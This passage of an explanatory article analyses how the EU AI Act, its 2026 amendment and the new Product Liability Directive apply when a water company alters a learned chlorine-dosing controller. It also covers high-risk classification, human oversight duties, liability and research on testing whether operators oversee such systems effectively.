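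Asking the controller for the explanation again may not reproduce the original, because the controller could have new rules by then and a language model can word its answer differently each time. A useful record would include the original explanation, the versions of the controller and the explanation software, the measurements they used, and the operator's own reason for accepting the proposal. It should also state the expected benefit, so that someone can compare it with the result.

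Under section 50.59, a company must keep records of changes to a nuclear facility until its licence ends, but records of changes to procedures for only five years. A revised procedure can stay in use much longer than that, and by then the people who remember why they changed it may have left.

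## European law on altering high-risk AI systems

The US rules for hazardous plants apply whatever technology controls the plant, while the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, specifically regulates AI software. The Act's most detailed duties concern AI systems classed as high-risk. A company that alters one of these systems can take on the legal duties of the company that built it.

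In the Act, "operator" is a collective term for companies and other bodies, and doesn't refer to the person at the controls. It covers the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name; the deployer, which uses the system in its work; and importers, distributors and a few others. At a waterworks, the controller's supplier is usually the provider and the water company is the deployer. The employee who supervises the controller has no separate duties under the Act. (Below, "operator" still means that employee.)

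### A start date of December 2027

As of December 2026, the high-risk rules are law but do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set later dates because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for a list of sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure |
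| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as lifts |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

The rules don't apply to a controller that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. The cutoff applies to the first unit of each type and model, so a supplier that sells one unit in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years. Systems meant for public authorities, which might include a city's waterworks, must comply by 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

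Revising an older controller can bring it under the rules for the first time. The law does not fully settle how large the revision must be. A recital (a non-binding explanatory remark) in the 2024 Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which the Act defines. A recital in the 2026 amendment protects older models as long as their design "remains unchanged", which sounds stricter. Neither recital makes clear how to treat a learned controller that retrains every night.

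### Which controllers are high-risk

These rules apply to a controller only if it is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to generate its outputs. A learned controller qualifies, but the tank's controller, which has two handwritten rules, almost certainly doesn't. Predictive controllers and controllers computed from a specification are harder to classify. Commission guidance from 2025 excludes some established optimisation methods from the definition, but the 2026 amendment lists AI systems based on "search and optimisation" among the technologies for assessment bodies.

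The list of sensitive uses covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits this category to systems whose user has been formally identified by an EU country as a critical entity. The same controller could therefore be high-risk in a large city but not in a small town. A supplier may not know which customers have this status, so the draft suggests that customers ask for a compliant product without revealing why.

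Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, optimisation or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A dosing controller whose failure would endanger health and safety is therefore covered even if its supplier advertises it as a way to save chemicals.

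The European Commission's draft examples show how fine the distinctions are.

| System | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for monitoring a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
| Detection of grid anomalies to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detection of grid anomalies for a person to check | No |
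| Warning of an impending power cut, which grid staff can act on | No |
| Forecasts of electricity demand, with safety functions handled separately | No |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart. The draft also states that human involvement does not change a system's classification, yet it excludes the second detector partly because a person checks its output. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gave 23 July 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft.

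A learned controller that sets a city's chlorine dose probably counts as high-risk, although neither water example is a controller that sets doses or pressures itself. A recital of the 2024 Act describes safety components of infrastructure as "not necessary in order for the system to function", which could exclude a plant's main controller. But the draft counts software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, and the amended definition covers dangerous failures.

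Under the draft, companies should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. An independent device that caps the chlorine dose might keep the controller out of the high-risk class. If the water company later disconnects that device, the reason for the lenient classification no longer applies, although nobody has changed the controller or its purpose. The Act's rules on altered systems don't clearly cover this case.

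Several controllers from earlier sections fall outside the infrastructure category. The European Commission's draft includes district cooling but not an ordinary building's chillers. It also excludes the safety components of nuclear energy production, which other EU law covers. Chemical reactors aren't on the list either, though a reactor's controller could be high-risk as a safety component of pressure equipment.

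The product route to high-risk classification applies when EU law requires an independent assessment of the product. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the operation of lift doors as an example and also mentions software that optimises household appliances, where a malfunction could injure someone.

Since the European Union amended the Act in 2026, most of it no longer applies directly to machinery, including factory robots. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must carry over the provisions on human oversight and logs, among others, but does not have to carry over the Act's duties for deployers. Machinery law also has its own rule that anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties.

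### What an operator must be able to do

Article 14 of the European Union's Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
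- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A safe state sometimes requires equipment to keep running. If the waterworks' controller stops and the chlorine pump stops with it, untreated water flows to people's homes. The stop button therefore has to switch control to something else, as in the cooling trials, where the conventional rules took over.

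Article 14 doesn't require an explanation of every action. A provider could try to meet it with training, a clear display and good instructions. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but this right excludes critical infrastructure, so someone could not use it to ask why a controller cut off their water supply.

Article 26 requires the water company, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must monitor the controller and, if it has reason to think that normal use creates a serious risk, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell workers before it introduces a high-risk system in the workplace.

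High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, including ones that help identify dangerous situations or substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a suitable period, normally at least six months. Like the US rules, the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to record the explanation that led to a change.

### When the user becomes the provider

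The definition of a substantial modification has two parts. In a simplified form, a change to a system already in use counts if it is

not planned in the original assessment AND (affects compliance OR changes the assessed purpose)

Compliance means meeting the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A change that makes a controller safer might still count as a substantial modification, because the definition refers to compliance being "affected", not reduced.

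Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, makes a substantial modification that leaves the system high-risk, or changes the purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The European Commission wrote in its draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on these three cases.

The new provider needs a risk management process, technical documentation, a quality management system and a fresh assessment before it uses the modified controller. For critical infrastructure, the provider does this assessment itself, so the company that wanted the change also judges whether the result complies. A provider that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, the higher of these limits applies.

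The original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system under the Act, but it has to help the new provider. The European Union's 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing where relevant. An operator needs much of this before changing the system, but the new duty starts only once somebody else has become the provider. Information showing that the change was a bad idea could therefore arrive too late to prevent it.

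If a controller keeps learning, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications when the provider planned them in advance and described them in the original assessment. A chemical plant might use approved ranges in a similar way for management of change. It is still unclear how precise the provider's description has to be.

### Three changes at a waterworks

Suppose that the high-risk rules already apply and that a water company identified as a critical entity buys a learned controller that sets the chlorine dose. The supplier has assessed the controller as high-risk. The documentation allows a target concentration of 0.2 to 0.5 milligrams per litre, and a constraint prevents the controller from raising the dose by more than 10% an hour. All the numbers are invented.

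| Change | Planned in the assessment? | Effect on compliance or purpose | Provider afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target raised from 0.3 to 0.4 | Yes | None | Supplier |
| Hourly limit removed | No | Affects risk management and robustness | Water company |
| Controller retrained to close valves when it detects contamination | No | Adds a new purpose | Water company |

The first change is ordinary use. The company remains a deployer and must follow the instructions and monitor the result. If the documentation allows 0.4 only under certain conditions, such as cold water, the operator must also check that those conditions are met.

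The second change might begin with an accurate explanation, that the hourly limit keeps the controller from reaching its target on busy mornings. The operator then asks an engineer to remove the limit. But the limit also protects people if the chlorine sensor fails and reads zero. Without it, the controller could run the pump at full power at once, whereas with it the dose can rise by at most 33% in three hours (1.1³ ≈ 1.33), which gives staff time to notice.

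Removing the limit is therefore very likely a substantial modification, and the company becomes the provider. If the supplier removes it at the company's request, the supplier remains the provider and must repeat the assessment. An operator who only sets the dose by hand for a morning is using the override that Article 14 requires. Disabling the limit for a morning is harder to classify, because the definition of substantial modification has no exception for short changes.

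In the third case, the company takes on the provider's duties for a system that can cut off a district's water. The company needs evidence that the controller detects contamination reliably, and that operators can tell when it has closed a valve for no good reason. The supplier's tests of chlorine dosing can't provide this evidence.

The result would be similar if the company had started with a pump scheduler that wasn't high-risk, but the supplier might not have to help. Under the 2026 amendment, a supplier doesn't have to provide documentation or assistance if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The company would then have to assess the controller with whatever information it already had.

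### Claims by injured people

The AI Act mainly sets companies' obligations to regulators. Someone made ill by the water would turn to liability law, which is also changing this month. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

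Manufacturers are liable for harm from a defective product even if they weren't careless. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can be liable for defects those updates introduce, or for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

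Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes doesn't count, so the water company could not use the directive to recover the cost of its burst pipes.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets a threshold for substantial modification, the directive uses that threshold, so the AI Act's definition should matter here. It is less clear that a company "puts into service" a controller that it modifies and keeps using. A recital points towards liability, because it treats a product substantially modified by a software update or by continuous learning as newly supplied at the time of the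 modification. No court has yet decided the point.

The company has a defence if the defect concerns a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. Suppose too much chlorine injures a resident after the company removes the hourly limit. The company would probably be liable as the manufacturer if the missing limit caused the injury. It could use the defence if the cause was an older fault in the supplier's software that the limit would not have contained. A record of what the company changed would help to establish the cause.

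An injured person rarely has such records. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs, test results, the change record and any saved explanation. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. Courts can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters if the evidence is a neural network's weights.

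The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the product caused the damage through an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances

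The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the claim can arise up to ten years after the product entered the market, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear. The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, so a company that deletes them after that minimum may no longer have the evidence when it is sued. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so courts will have to decide how to treat records that a company lawfully deleted before anyone complained.

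If the company only chooses a bad setpoint within the documented range, it doesn't become a manufacturer. A resident would have to bring a different kind of claim, usually for negligence under national law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive meant to make such claims easier when AI is involved.

### Green's objection to human oversight

The AI Act assumes that people can oversee a high-risk system if it is properly designed and they are properly trained. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that they tend to defer to poor algorithms or override good ones for bad reasons.

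The policies may then do harm as well as fail to help. If a law permits a risky algorithm provided a person supervises it, the supervision makes the algorithm look acceptable without correcting its faults. It also lets agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to front-line staff, much as in a moral crumple zone. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Both justifications would need democratic review.

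Green writes about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A waterworks, however, can measure its chlorine within minutes and train its staff on a simulator, so its operators have a better chance of learning from mistakes. But they may also have far less time to decide, and they get little practice when the controller is reliable.

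Defenders of the Act can reply that oversight is only one of its safeguards. Providers must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and give deployers information and training. They must also meet requirements for accuracy and robustness. A provider that knows its controller mishandles a failed sensor can't lawfully leave the fault in place and rely on the operator to catch it. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider also can't make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement.

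A second reply is that oversight fails for identifiable reasons. Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an effective overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. An employer can provide much of this, for example through better displays, shorter shifts and clear authority to stop the system.

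These replies answer Green's claim that oversight rules necessarily legitimise flawed systems, but not the claim that people often oversee them badly. Article 14 doesn't expressly require a provider to test whether real operators catch real errors. Since infrastructure providers assess their own compliance, a provider could conclude that oversight is effective by listing the display, the training course and the stop button. Requiring the evidence Green demands would improve the Act, even if the rest of the argument is too pessimistic.

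### Testing whether oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) examines how an assessor could obtain that evidence. A checklist takes few resources, but a system can pass it without anyone overseeing it well. Experiments with people are more informative, but they take more resources and their results depend on the setting. Langer and colleagues also point out that the standards are hard to turn into measurements, and that it is unclear when a test needs repeating.

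At the invented waterworks from the section on interventions, such an experiment would measure how often operators correct wrong actions and spoil right ones. Suppose the true correction rate is 70%, and the assessor wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the judgments are independent, the number of wrong actions needed is

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323

This precision matters because a fall from 70% to 60% was enough to make the detailed explanation harmful in that example. If the controller is wrong 2% of the time, operators would have to review about 16,000 actions to see 323 errors. At one action every five minutes, that takes eight weeks of continuous operation.

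An assessor can plant errors more often in a simulator, where no wrong dose reaches anyone. But operators who meet an error every few minutes stay more alert than they would on a quiet night shift, so the test would probably overestimate how many errors they catch in practice. The assessor could run both a short test with many errors and a longer one with few, and report the results separately.

Automation bias is difficult to regulate for a related reason. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, although working conditions that the deployer controls also contribute to it. An operator who is fully aware of the bias can still accept a wrong dose at 4 a.m. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers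 answer for the result.

Those standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management, and that the others were still in development. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. If the standard on oversight contains only a checklist, a provider will gain that presumption by passing the checklist.

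The European Union's 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on provisions including Articles 14, 25 and 26. The guidelines could state when a modification invalidates an earlier oversight test. The water company that trained its chlorine controller to close valves would need a new test, since its operators have practised spotting wrong doses but never had to recognise a false contamination alarm.
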